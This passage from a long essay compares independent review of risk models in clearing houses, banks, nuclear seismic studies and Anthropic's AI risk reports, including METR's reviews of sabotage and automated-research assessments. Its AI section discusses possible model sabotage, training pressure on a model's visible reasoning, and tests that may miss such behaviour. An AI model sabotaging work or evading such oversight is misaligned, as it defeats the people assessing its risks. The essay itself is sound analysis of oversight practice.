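One finding was that Nasdaq required the same minimum capital from every member in a category, whatever the size of the member's positions, and checked this only once a year, using annual reports. The margin model estimated how far prices could move, but Nasdaq did not adequately check whether a member could pay if the estimate proved too low. Nasdaq also kept derivative contracts connected with the default for ten months, although EU law allowed it to hold them only as long as necessary to reduce its risk.

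Another finding was that Nasdaq had misapplied an approved model. In 2015 a type of electricity certificate switched from euros to Swedish kronor. Nasdaq failed to convert the new amounts back into euros before setting them off against contracts that were still in euros. A krona was worth about a tenth of a euro, so treating 200 kronor as 200 euros makes the amount about ten times too large. Nasdaq discovered the error in November 2018, when it led to obviously incorrect margins. On November 26 alone, Nasdaq had collected around €50 million too little, and a single member accounted for about €42 million of the shortfall.

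Two specialists were responsible for these models and checked each other's work, but Nasdaq had no written record of their procedure. Finansinspektionen thought that proper tests before the change went live could have caught the mistake. It lasted three years, through several of the annual validations that the rules require. After some confused reporting abroad, Finansinspektionen (2021) later clarified that it had not examined whether this error contributed to the losses from the default.

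A company may reasonably treat years of supervisory review without objection as a sign that its rules are good enough, and it then has less reason to question them itself. Nasdaq's defence raises this problem. Finansinspektionen had looked at Nasdaq's membership rules in annual reviews, and Nasdaq told the court that it had been informed in 2014, 2015 and 2018 that they were acceptable. It argued that a company must be able to rely on such an answer. Finansinspektionen replied that it had given no such assurance and that these reviews don't lead to final conclusions about compliance. The warning stood despite Nasdaq's argument.

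### Banks and the limits of testing

Banks face the same approval requirement but have fewer chances to test their estimates. A clearing house can compare a two-day margin with market prices every day. A bank that estimates the chance of default within a year has to wait a year for each result, and it will see very few defaults among good borrowers.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers and gives each a 0.38% chance of default, the median estimate in the German study described earlier. It should expect 3.8 defaults a year. If the estimate is correct and defaults are independent, six or more borrowers will still default in about 18% of years, so one year with six defaults is weak evidence that the estimate is too low. Recessions make a single year's result even harder to interpret because they cause many firms to default together. A bank can therefore understate risk considerably for several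 years before its validators have good statistical evidence of it.

Using data on many banks, Behn and colleagues found in the 2016 version of their study that the default rates German banks estimated for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. On €1 billion of loans, that means €5 million to €10 million more in default each year than the banks had estimated. If a bank recovers half of that extra amount, it loses an extra €2.5 million to €5 million.

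Approval also gave banks a commercial advantage. Behn and colleagues found that large banks held less capital after the reform and expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had not adopted the new models. A large bank whose model underestimated risk could therefore win business from a smaller bank that still used the older, standard rules. Supervisors who approved such a model affected competition as well as the bank's safety.

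The best defense of the banks is that a gap between estimates and defaults can have other causes. A bank may intend its estimate as an average over good and bad years, which will look too low when compared with defaults during a recession even if it is right in the long run. Banks may also have moved the loans they understood best to the new system first, in which case a lower estimate could have been more accurate.

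A recession could explain why defaults in the German data exceeded the estimates, but not why two banks reported different risks for the same firm in the same year. Better information could explain why the banks disagreed, but then the lower estimates should have been closer to actual defaults. Together, these causes could explain much of the evidence, but they don't easily explain why Behn and colleagues found a wider gap where banks gained more from a low estimate. Some of the understatement was therefore probably a response to the capital rules, though how much is uncertain.

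### Effective challenge in the United States

In 2011 American bank supervisors issued guidance on models, usually called SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. One of its central principles is "effective challenge", which means critical examination of a model by people who are objective, understand it well enough to find its weaknesses, and have enough influence to get it changed. The reviewers can be bank employees.

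The requirement of influence makes this standard more demanding than an ordinary second opinion. If a validator finds that a default estimate is too low, but the manager files the report and keeps the estimate, the validator has not provided an effective challenge. Canada's peer reviewers had to be outsiders, but the insurer's actuary could keep her figure when they disagreed. A bank employee with the authority to stop a model may achieve more than an outside reviewer without that authority, provided that the employee's pay and promotion don't depend on the people who want to use the model.

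RiskTemplate (2026), which sells compliance documents, says that insurers, asset managers and financial technology firms also based their own rules on SR 11-7 because it was the most concrete text available.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank supervisors, the OCC and the FDIC, replaced it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents they withdrew, including a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. In its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve expects the new text to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes a materiality-based approach in which a bank puts more effort into the models that matter most.

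The new guidance sets no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements, as FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* notes. This probably lets banks spend less time on trivial models. But it also leaves a validator with fewer rules to cite when a manager resists her criticism, which may weaken her influence inside the bank.

The supervisors left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because they considered these models "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. For now, banks must decide for themselves how to validate these models. In July 2026 the supervisors were still planning a request for information on the subject.

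### What approval before use achieved

Because Finansinspektionen had approved Nasdaq's margin model, it had a clear standard to enforce. Nasdaq argued that the currency error hadn't broken the margin rule, because any model that covered at least 99% of movements was acceptable. Finansinspektionen answered that the law required the margin produced by the approved model, which Nasdaq had by then set to cover 99.5%. It did not have to prove that the lower margin was unreasonable, as an employer must when it challenges a pension actuary's assumptions. A clearing house with a cautious approved model can't collect less than the model requires and later argue that the amount was enough.

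This protection is only as good as the approved model. Nasdaq did not have to evade the rules to apply its discount for related prices, and the authorities' approval of an assumption gives a clearing house no reason to revisit it. An annual validation should re-examine such assumptions, but validators who rely mainly on back tests will tend to pass a model until the year it fails.

Approval can also delay improvements. Article 49 covers increases in margin as well as decreases, and Nasdaq raised its margins on positions like Aas's within days of the default. A clearing house that needs a new model to raise margins may have to wait for approval while its members remain exposed. Before the latest reform, EACH, the association of European clearing houses, argued that clearing houses have less incentive to improve their models if every change counts as significant. The association has an interest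 in lighter rules, but its argument is sound for changes that make a model more cautious. The authorities could review those changes after a clearing house has applied them, while still requiring approval before any reduction in margin.

It is hard to measure how many failures validation has prevented. BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counts only three failed clearing houses in fifty years: Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987. All three failed long before EMIR existed, but failures are so rare that their absence since then is weak evidence that Article 49 works. Supervisors could learn more by asking several clearing houses to calculate the margin on the same portfolio, much as Behn and colleagues compared different banks' estimates for the same firm. A clearing house that asked for half as much margin as the others would then have to explain why before anyone defaulted.

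## Earthquake estimates for nuclear plants and review during the work

The owner of a nuclear plant has to estimate the risk of earthquakes so rare that none may strike during the plant's lifetime, so it can't test its estimates daily as a clearing house can test its margins. Experts have to use their judgement in place of much of the missing data. In the American method for these estimates, outside experts review the work from the first plan to the final report.

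### Reading a hazard curve

A seismic hazard curve gives the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed each level of strength. Engineers often measure strength as the ground's peak acceleration, in units of g, the acceleration of gravity. To draw the curve, experts first list the faults and zones that could produce earthquakes and estimate how often each one does so. They then estimate how hard each earthquake would shake the site, and add up the results:

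yearly frequency of exceeding a level = sum, over all possible earthquakes, of (how often it occurs × the chance that it shakes the site harder than that level)

Savy, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, estimated the earthquake hazard for the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. His median estimate gave a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 that shaking would exceed 0.08 g, and 1 in 5,000 that it would exceed 0.19 g. Over 40 years, those probabilities come to about 3.9% and 0.8%.

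Designing for the rarer shaking therefore means planning for more than twice the acceleration. If the experts had underestimated the frequency of strong shaking by a factor of five, the true 1-in-1,000 level would be 0.19 g rather than the estimated 0.08 g. A plant owner benefits from a low hazard estimate because the plant then needs less reinforcement, or an old plant can keep running without any.

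### Two studies of the same plants

In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, did the other. Both relied on panels of experts. The experts within each study disagreed, and the two studies' averages also differed. According to NRC's *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates*, Livermore's estimates were systematically higher for yearly probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the range that usually contributes most to a plant's seismic risk.

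The utilities paid for the study that gave the lower figures, but the Seismic Working Group's findings suggest another reason for the gap. The group, which questioned three of the investigators in March 1991, concluded that the studies were very similar. It found that a single expert, known in the records as AE5, dominated the Livermore study's results, and that the study's average curve might therefore be unrealistic.

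One expert can greatly change the average estimate. Suppose four experts put the yearly probability of some level of shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is still 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 4,800. The fifth expert may be right, and we can't determine that from the arithmetic.

In early 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Some sponsors wanted it to decide between the two studies, but the committee chose to design a better procedure for future ones. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) sets out that procedure. The committee had concluded that studies usually differed because of how they used their experts, not because of technical disagreements.

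In a review, the National Academies thought the committee's most important message was that choosing experts carefully and handling their discussions skilfully improve the result. The committee also expected its procedure to give stable results.

A joint SSHAC study by government and industry, which ran from April 2008 to December 2011, replaced the 1980s models of where earthquakes start in the region. Power Magazine's *Heed New Seismic Model, NRC Tells Nuclear Plants in Central, Eastern U.S* put its cost at $7 million.

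### Evaluators, proponents and resource experts

The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, issued in October 2018, gives each expert a defined role. A resource expert presents data, such as a record of past earthquakes, and explains its limitations without arguing for any conclusion. A proponent expert argues for a particular model and defends it against questions. The evaluators question both, decide which interpretations are defensible, and build the model that produces the hazard curve. An evaluator may have to judge her own model as critically as anyone else's. She can temporarily act as its proponent, as long as everyone knows she has changed roles.

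The evaluators' task is to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the range is the lowest and highest defensible values, and the body is how probability is spread between them.

Suppose a fault slips two metres in each large earthquake, but geologists disagree about how fast strain builds up on it. The evaluators might give these weights:

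| Slip rate | Weight | Average time between earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm a year | 60% | 2,000 years |
| 2 mm a year | 30% | 1,000 years |
| 3 mm a year | 10% | 667 years |

The weighted average of the three yearly frequencies is one earthquake in about 1,330 years. A real study has many such choices and combines them in a branching diagram called a logic tree.

The evaluators don't have to include every theory, but they must give written reasons for leaving one out. The NRC also warns them against keeping an indefensible theory at a low weight just to appear inclusive. Leaving out too much is probably the more common error, because experts tend to be too sure of their estimates and to stay too close to the first number they see.

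If the owner has already chosen a reactor design that can withstand a certain level of shaking, the experts may lean towards a hazard estimate just below that level. The NRC's guidelines therefore recommend showing them early results only in relative terms, such as multiples of a base case, so that they can see which assumptions matter most without seeing whether the plant would pass. A pension actuary has no such protection, since she can easily work out how much a lower discount rate would add to an employer's bill.

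A study can follow the procedure at any of four levels.

| Level | Evaluators | Review panel | Contact with other experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About two | At least two | Little or none |
| 2 | A small team | At least two | Individual meetings, calls or emails |
| 3 | Teams of five or more | Four to seven, ideally five | Workshops |
| 4 | Five to ten individuals, or four to six small teams, for each half of the study | Four to seven | Workshops |

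One half of a full study deals with the sources of earthquakes and the other with the resulting ground motion. At Level 3, each team agrees on one model. At Level 4, each expert or small team builds its own, and a facilitator combines them, often with equal weights. An outlying expert could still pull up the average, as AE5 apparently did, but he would first have to defend his view against the others.

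Cost rises most between Levels 2 and 3. The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equally reliable, and most nuclear studies now use Level 3 because it is easier to manage.

### What the review panel does

The plant owner, as sponsor, appoints a project manager and may suggest a chair for the review panel. The chair and the project manager choose the other members, and the project manager signs their contracts. At Level 3, the panel's work then goes roughly as follows.

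1. It reviews the project plan, including the choice of evaluators, and attends the first meeting.
2. It attends a workshop on the available data and a second one on competing models. It sees the list of speakers for the second in advance and can suggest others.
3. It sends written comments after each workshop, and one or more members watch the evaluators' working meetings.
4. At a third workshop, it questions the evaluators directly about their preliminary model.
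5. It hears a briefing on the final model before the last calculations, and later reviews the draft report.
6. It writes a closing letter once the final report is out.

The panel may point out missing data and ask the evaluators to justify any choice, but it may not choose for them. In the fault example, a member who would have given the slowest slip rate a weight of 40% can insist on seeing the evidence for 60%, but she can't require the evaluators to use her figure. NRC tells members that their duty is to decide whether the evaluators have adequately justified the model, not whether they agree with it.

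In its closing letter, the panel judges whether the project followed the procedure for its level and whether the evaluators have defended and documented their technical judgements. The owner needs this letter for the study to be complete, and the panel can withhold it. The regulator still decides for itself whether to accept the study, accept it with exceptions or reject it, though NRC describes rejection of a properly conducted study as "highly unlikely".

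Much depends on the panel because, according to the guidelines, no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right range. Engineers can check part of the curves by pooling data from many sites. Across the 62 plants that Power Magazine counted in the central and eastern states, shaking with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 at each site should occur at one of them about every 16 years. But shaking with a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, which is in the range that matters most for safety, would occur at one of them only about every 1,600 years.

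### Waiting until the end

A late-stage review begins when the study is effectively finished. The 2018 guidelines rule it out at every level, even for a small Level 1 study, because fixing a serious omission found that late might mean repeating almost all of the work. The regional study took nearly four years and $7 million. If reviewers had found at the end that half of it rested on an incomplete list of earthquakes, redoing that half might have taken another two years and $3.5 million. Reviewers who know how much work a correction would require may persuade themselves that the omission is minor.

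Reviewing throughout the work has a different drawback. By the time the panel writes its closing letter, its members have spent years attending workshops, suggesting speakers and commenting on the preliminary model. They have also held closed meetings with the project's leaders at the end of each workshop day. A member who accepted an approach at the second workshop will find it awkward to reject it in the final report, as would a Canadian reviewer who had advised an actuary during the year.

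The NRC tells panel members to stay objective and avoid being drawn into the evaluators' work. This is sensible, but it relies on members to notice when they are losing their distance. The regulator may also lack a fresh view at the end, because the guidelines strongly recommend that it attend the workshops too. One or two reviewers who had taken no part in the study could read the finished report for a small fraction of the study's cost. They would be less likely to catch a problem while it was still easy to fix, but they might question an assumption that the participants had stopped noticing.

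### Diablo Canyon after Fukushima

Diablo Canyon is a nuclear plant on the central California coast, owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). Its engineers first designed it for an earthquake with a peak acceleration of 0.20 g and then for one with twice that acceleration, 0.40 g, which they called the double design earthquake. In 1977 they added a third, considerably stronger standard, based on the nearby Hosgri fault. The strongest shaking recorded at the site is 0.042 g, from a magnitude 6.5 earthquake in 2003.

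PG&E has run its own earthquake research programme for the plant since 1984. In 2011 it published an estimate for the Shoreline fault, another fault close to the plant. The estimate was deterministic, meaning that PG&E calculated the shaking from selected earthquakes but not how probable each level of shaking was.

The SSHAC study began with a workshop in November 2011. In March 2012, a year after the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, the NRC required owners of American nuclear plants to re-estimate their earthquake hazard using current methods. PG&E then split its work into two Level 3 studies, one of earthquake sources and one of ground motion, each with its own review panel. The last workshops took place in March 2014.

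The study also had to consider an additional offshore fault proposed by a dissenting geologist, Dr. Hamilton. PG&E concluded from its own seismic surveys that the data did not support his fault, but said that the SSHAC study would consider the general aspects of his model. The SSHAC roles are useful in such disputes because the evaluators have to give reasons for rejecting a model. It would have been better if PG&E, which was paying for the study, had not announced its conclusion first.

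PG&E's *Response to NRC Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)* (2015) gave the results. In its closing letter, the ground-motion panel found that the study met the expectations for Level 3, but asked for more justification of how the model applied directivity to the site. Directivity, the tendency of shaking to be stronger in the direction in which a fault breaks, matters for a plant close to long faults.

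The evaluators had replied to the panel, but the issue was still open when PG&E sent its figures to the NRC on March 11, 2015. PG&E promised to submit the resolution later. Although the panel had been involved throughout, it made its last request too late for the issue to be settled before PG&E used the estimate. The NRC now suggests that regulators ask, among other questions, whether any unresolved panel comment could significantly affect the results.

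Engineers compare these estimates across a range of frequencies because a stiff pipe responds to fast shaking and a tall structure to slower shaking. The new estimate was higher than the double design earthquake between 1 and 10 hertz (cycles per second), so under the NRC's rules PG&E had to carry out a full assessment of the plant's seismic risk.

In October 2012, the NRC had told PG&E to use the double design earthquake for comparison, not the stronger Hosgri standard. PG&E relied on the Hosgri standard and an older study of the plant's safety margins to argue that Diablo Canyon was safe to operate in the meantime. It also dropped a quicker interim evaluation that it had promised in 2013, saying it would learn nothing new and needed the specialists for the full assessment.

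The two SSHAC panels reviewed how hard the ground might shake, and neither had the job of checking those arguments about what the plant could withstand. PG&E's *Diablo Canyon Power Plant Seismic & Flooding Hazards Re-evaluation* (2015), a fact sheet for the public, said that nothing needed for a safe shutdown was sensitive to shaking below 3 hertz. If a claim like this were mistaken, an owner could reach the wrong conclusion about safety even with an excellent hazard curve.

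In December 2016, 21 months after the submission, NRC staff found the new hazard estimate suitable for the remaining assessments. PG&E delivered the full risk assessment in April 2018. The NRC used a panel of three of its own division directors for the next stage of the decision.

### The 2018 guidelines and the 2024 update

The October 2018 edition appears to be the latest revision of the SSHAC guidelines. It replaced 2012 guidance that covered only Levels 3 and 4, and it set minimum requirements for Levels 1 and 2. Many people had treated Level 1 as a label for any ordinary hazard study. Under the new edition, a Level 1 study needs a panel of at least two reviewers who take part during the work.

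The other main change is that NRC now recommends testing an existing study by comparing it with a new Level 1 study based on current information, because new data can make a hazard curve out of date. Depending on the difference, the owner may keep the old study, revise part of it or replace it.

PG&E updated its Diablo Canyon earthquake estimate with a Level 1 study in 2023 and early 2024. Under the schedule in *Diablo Canyon Updated Seismic Assessment*, the review panel was to receive the draft on December 18 and comment by January 10, over the holidays. It was to receive the final report on January 22, and its closing letter was due ten days later, the same day the report was to go to stakeholders. The panel had followed the earlier work, but ten days left it little time to reconsider.

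This time a second group reviewed the result after its release. *IPRP Report No. 8* says California's utilities commission decided in August 2010 to convene its own panel, the Independent Peer Review Panel, for the plant's seismic studies. After the update came out on February 1, 2024, the panel's requests included a new ranking of which uncertain inputs most affected the estimated shaking. The panel expected PG&E to answer in writing and planned a second report on the answer.

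Diablo Canyon had one panel that could influence the estimate before publication and another, less involved in the work, that reviewed it afterwards. PG&E could have dealt with a request like the state panel's more easily in November, when the evaluators were still presenting changes to the model.

The argument about the plant continued after both reviews. In March 2024, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, Friends of the Earth and Environmental Working Group asked the NRC to close the plant immediately because of its earthquake risk. The NRC later sent them a proposed decision for comment, according to its *Petitioners Request for Comment*. A 2025 Federal Register notice on the petition lists PG&E's 2015 submission and the staff's 2016 assessment among the relevant documents, so the 2015 study was still part of the dispute ten years later.

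### A panel that the owner pays

A SSHAC panel works under a contract with the project it reviews, and the plant owner funds the project. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had much the same relationship with the factories that hired them. Conflicts of interest do not automatically disqualify a SSHAC participant, but NRC describes documenting them as best practice.

The field is also small. K. J. Coppersmith, a consultant, helped write both the 1997 report and the 2018 guidelines. Experts who review one owner's study may hope to work on another owner's, so they may not want a reputation for withholding closing letters.

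The guidelines partly address this concern. Panel members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, and they should be prominent enough in their field to have a reputation to lose. Regulators can watch the workshops and read the panel's comments. An owner who hired a weak SSHAC panel would be doing so in view of the regulator and of proponents whose models the study had rejected. This openness is a protection, but it doesn't extend to the daily meetings, which are closed.

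A plant's owner may still try to get rid of a review panel even when the state chooses its members. *Written Statement* (2022), on the website of the advocacy group Committee to Bridge the Gap, alleges that emails showed PG&E exploring how and when the state's panel for Diablo Canyon could be disbanded.

Other critics thought the state panel was too passive. A4NR, a California group that campaigns on nuclear power, objected that the state had let PG&E spend $64.25 million of its customers' money on seismic studies that missed the six most significant contributors to the hazard. It complained that the panel had mostly reacted to work PG&E had already planned. A SSHAC panel sees the project plan at the start and can object if the owner is about to study the wrong things. The state panel was more independent of PG&E, but A4NR thought it had too little influence over what PG&E studied.

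A review could have both advantages. The regulator could choose the chair of a SSHAC panel, or approve the owner's choice, and the owners could pay panels through a common fund. The panel would still see the plan before the money was spent, and its members would no longer owe their appointment to the company whose estimate they were reviewing.

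## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviewers

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, assesses the models' catastrophic risks itself and publishes the results every three to six months. Outside experts have reviewed some of its assessments, generally after people were already using the models. These experts have less influence than the panels that follow a nuclear plant's earthquake study from the start.

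### What a risk report claims

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, sets the rules for risk reports. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and appears to be the latest. Each report must address at least four threats. The first is that people with basic technical training might use a model to make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second is that well-funded teams might use one to develop new weapons. The third is that AI systems a company relies on heavily might carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth is that AI systems might automate research, especially AI research, and cause the other dangers to arrive very quickly.

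For each threat, Anthropic describes what its models can do, which safeguards it uses and how much risk it thinks remains. It then rates the overall risk and explains whether the benefits of the models justify it. Anthropic's first risk report, *Risk Report* (February 2026), supports its conclusion about sabotage with numbered claims, including one about the company's experience with earlier models.

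Anthropic expresses the remaining risk in words such as "very low" or "low", and its policy doesn't require a probability. A supervisor can compare a bank's estimates with actual defaults, but nobody can test "very low" in that way.

Employees draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. Anthropic usually also asks some trusted outsiders for feedback. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Afterwards they send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members elect some of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company.

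The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on a marginal risk argument. This is the argument that a dangerous model adds little risk because other companies' models create much the same danger anyway.

A high rating used to have clearer consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But the company's own assessment still determines whether it must obtain an outside review.

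### When Anthropic must obtain a review

Anthropic intends to work towards comprehensive, public outside review of its risk reports. It calls the practice an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. For now, a review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. This could happen because models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It could also happen because AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because AI systems were doing the research. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times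 as efficient:

progress in a normal year = 3 × 3 = 9-fold

progress in a year at double speed = 9 × 9 = 81-fold

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. The July version makes clear that steady progress does not cross the threshold, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that steady progress may just continue, whereas the threshold should mark the start of a dramatic acceleration. Looking for that acceleration is sensible, but it means a company could depend heavily on AI for its research and remain below the threshold.

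Anthropic writes the definition and decides whether its models meet it. A European clearing house also classifies its own model changes, but under conditions that legislators wrote.

A report counts as significantly redacted if Anthropic has removed information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that a reader of the public version could not judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted. Anthropic also shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading.

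A weakness of this condition is that a company can rely on evidence it never put in the report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined a part of the February report that contained no specific redactions for the reviewers to assess. Yet that part's argument relied substantially on unpublished tests, monitoring and a staff survey. Under the policy's wording, such a report might not count as significantly redacted, although the public could not check its main evidence.

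The Trust can also request a review of all or part of any report, regardless of what the models can do. This power dates from April 29, 2026, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It may matter more than the compulsory rule because it doesn't depend on the company's conclusion about its own models. However, a review requested by the Trust may be private.

### Who may be a reviewer

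Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve them. Canadian insurers, by comparison, only had to tell their regulator whom they had chosen. But the Trust is part of Anthropic's governance, so its approval is a weaker safeguard than a regulator's would be.

Reviewers need significant experience of testing AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and should understand how such tests can mislead. The policy also sets minimum requirements on conflicts of interest. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and everyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also may not have a family or romantic relationship, or share a home, with anyone at the company.

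These tests would exclude a reviewer whose manager is married to an Anthropic employee, but not one whose best friend works there. They also set no waiting period for former employees. Someone who left Anthropic last month and sold her shares could in principle review its next report, whereas Canada's rules for insurers would make her wait three years.

Anthropic also wants reviewers who have reasons to be candid. Its example of an unsuitable team is one whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. A firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers and the rest from a government would not fit that description, but it could still lose most of its income by offending those developers. The policy does not specify who pays for the review. Stricter rules might exclude many of the few organisations able to do this work. The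 small field of earthquake experts has the same problem.

### Comments after the decision

Anthropic must send the report to the reviewers within one week of sending it to the board and the Trust. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it.

By the time outside reviewers comment on a risk report, the models it covers may have been in use for months. A report covers the models that were publicly available on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Suppose Anthropic releases a model on January 10 and publishes its next risk report on June 30. If the board receives the report on June 25, the reviewers must have it by July 2, and their comments are due by August 1, more than six months after the model's release.

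When Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it promises to publish an analysis of that model's risks, separate from its periodic risk reports. It makes a similar promise, with a 30-day deadline, for models that it uses only internally and that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. The rule requiring outside review covers the periodic reports but not these separate analyses.

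Anthropic says it will work towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this. The directors would then see the outside criticism alongside the company's own conclusion. This would be an improvement, but Anthropic could still release a model without the review, because it does not tie its risk reports to releases.

### METR's reviews of October 2025 and March 2026

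METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, has reviewed three of Anthropic's risk documents. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for possible future obligations under the policy.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models |
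| Official start | August 20 | February 11 | March 6 |
| Time taken | 69 days to the published review | 21 days until both versions went to Anthropic | 52 days until both versions went to Anthropic |
| Conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, because of outside evidence |
| Supporting argument | Mostly adequate | Several weak claims | Inadequate |
| Effect of Anthropic's changes | Significant issues fell from 6 to 3 and minor issues from 17 to 9 | 2 significant and 6 minor issues removed | 1 significant and 1 minor issue removed |

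For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided an unredacted draft of the report, sample data from its tests and a draft review by an internal team. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not held back anything researchers would consider essential for judging the model's most dangerous abilities.

Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which the company used as evidence about the model's behaviour. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had read only the finished report would probably have missed the problem.

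METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought some of Anthropic's claims might be overconfident. It also judged the redactions reasonable. On its recommendation, Anthropic added some information about how the new models differed from earlier ones. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic's team largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and it preferred to publish rather than wait until everyone agreed.

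METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6, which was already in public use. Anthropic gave METR a version of its report that included the five passages redacted from the public one, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it was less satisfied with the argument for that conclusion. It doubted that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour were sensitive enough, and found very limited evidence for an upper bound on what the model could do on its own.

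Anthropic also disclosed privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but it also thought undiscovered problems in the other experiments were slightly more likely than before.

Anthropic revised its report on March 3, before METR had finished reviewing it. METR therefore published two reviews, one of the original report and one of the revision, and advised readers to refer to the review of the original. According to METR (2026), the second review mostly just removed criticisms that Anthropic had addressed. Publishing both is good practice because it lets readers see which weaknesses Anthropic fixed after a reviewer objected.

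Both verdicts drew on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released the model. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A reviewer who had to finish before release would need stronger test results to reach the same conclusion. A later review is easier because it can use evidence from public use, but by then the public has already been exposed to the risk.

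### The survey of 16 employees

In May 2026 METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

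The key survey question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, which would be hard to call very low, each would have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

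The sample was also small. If one in six of the company's researchers had believed that the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time. METR treated the sample size as a minor issue and the lack of a lower answer option as a significant one, which seems right, because asking another 100 people the same question would still not have distinguished a 1% chance from a 40% chance.

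Five employees initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. It did not question the other employees in the same way, so anyone who had wrongly given a reassuring answer was less likely to correct it. METR saw no reason to suspect strong pressure on the five, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. It also noted that the survey's wording might have encouraged low estimates, since one heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see".

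METR also raised an objection that a better survey would not have answered. A model that cannot replace researchers completely might still do enough of their work to speed up AI progress dramatically, so showing that full automation is impossible would not be enough to show that the risk is very low.

METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed in the end because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating an important field of research. As with two of Anthem's rate requests in California, the conclusion was acceptable even though the argument for it was inadequate. Reviewers have to judge the two separately because a flawed method can produce a sound conclusion once and a wrong one the next time.

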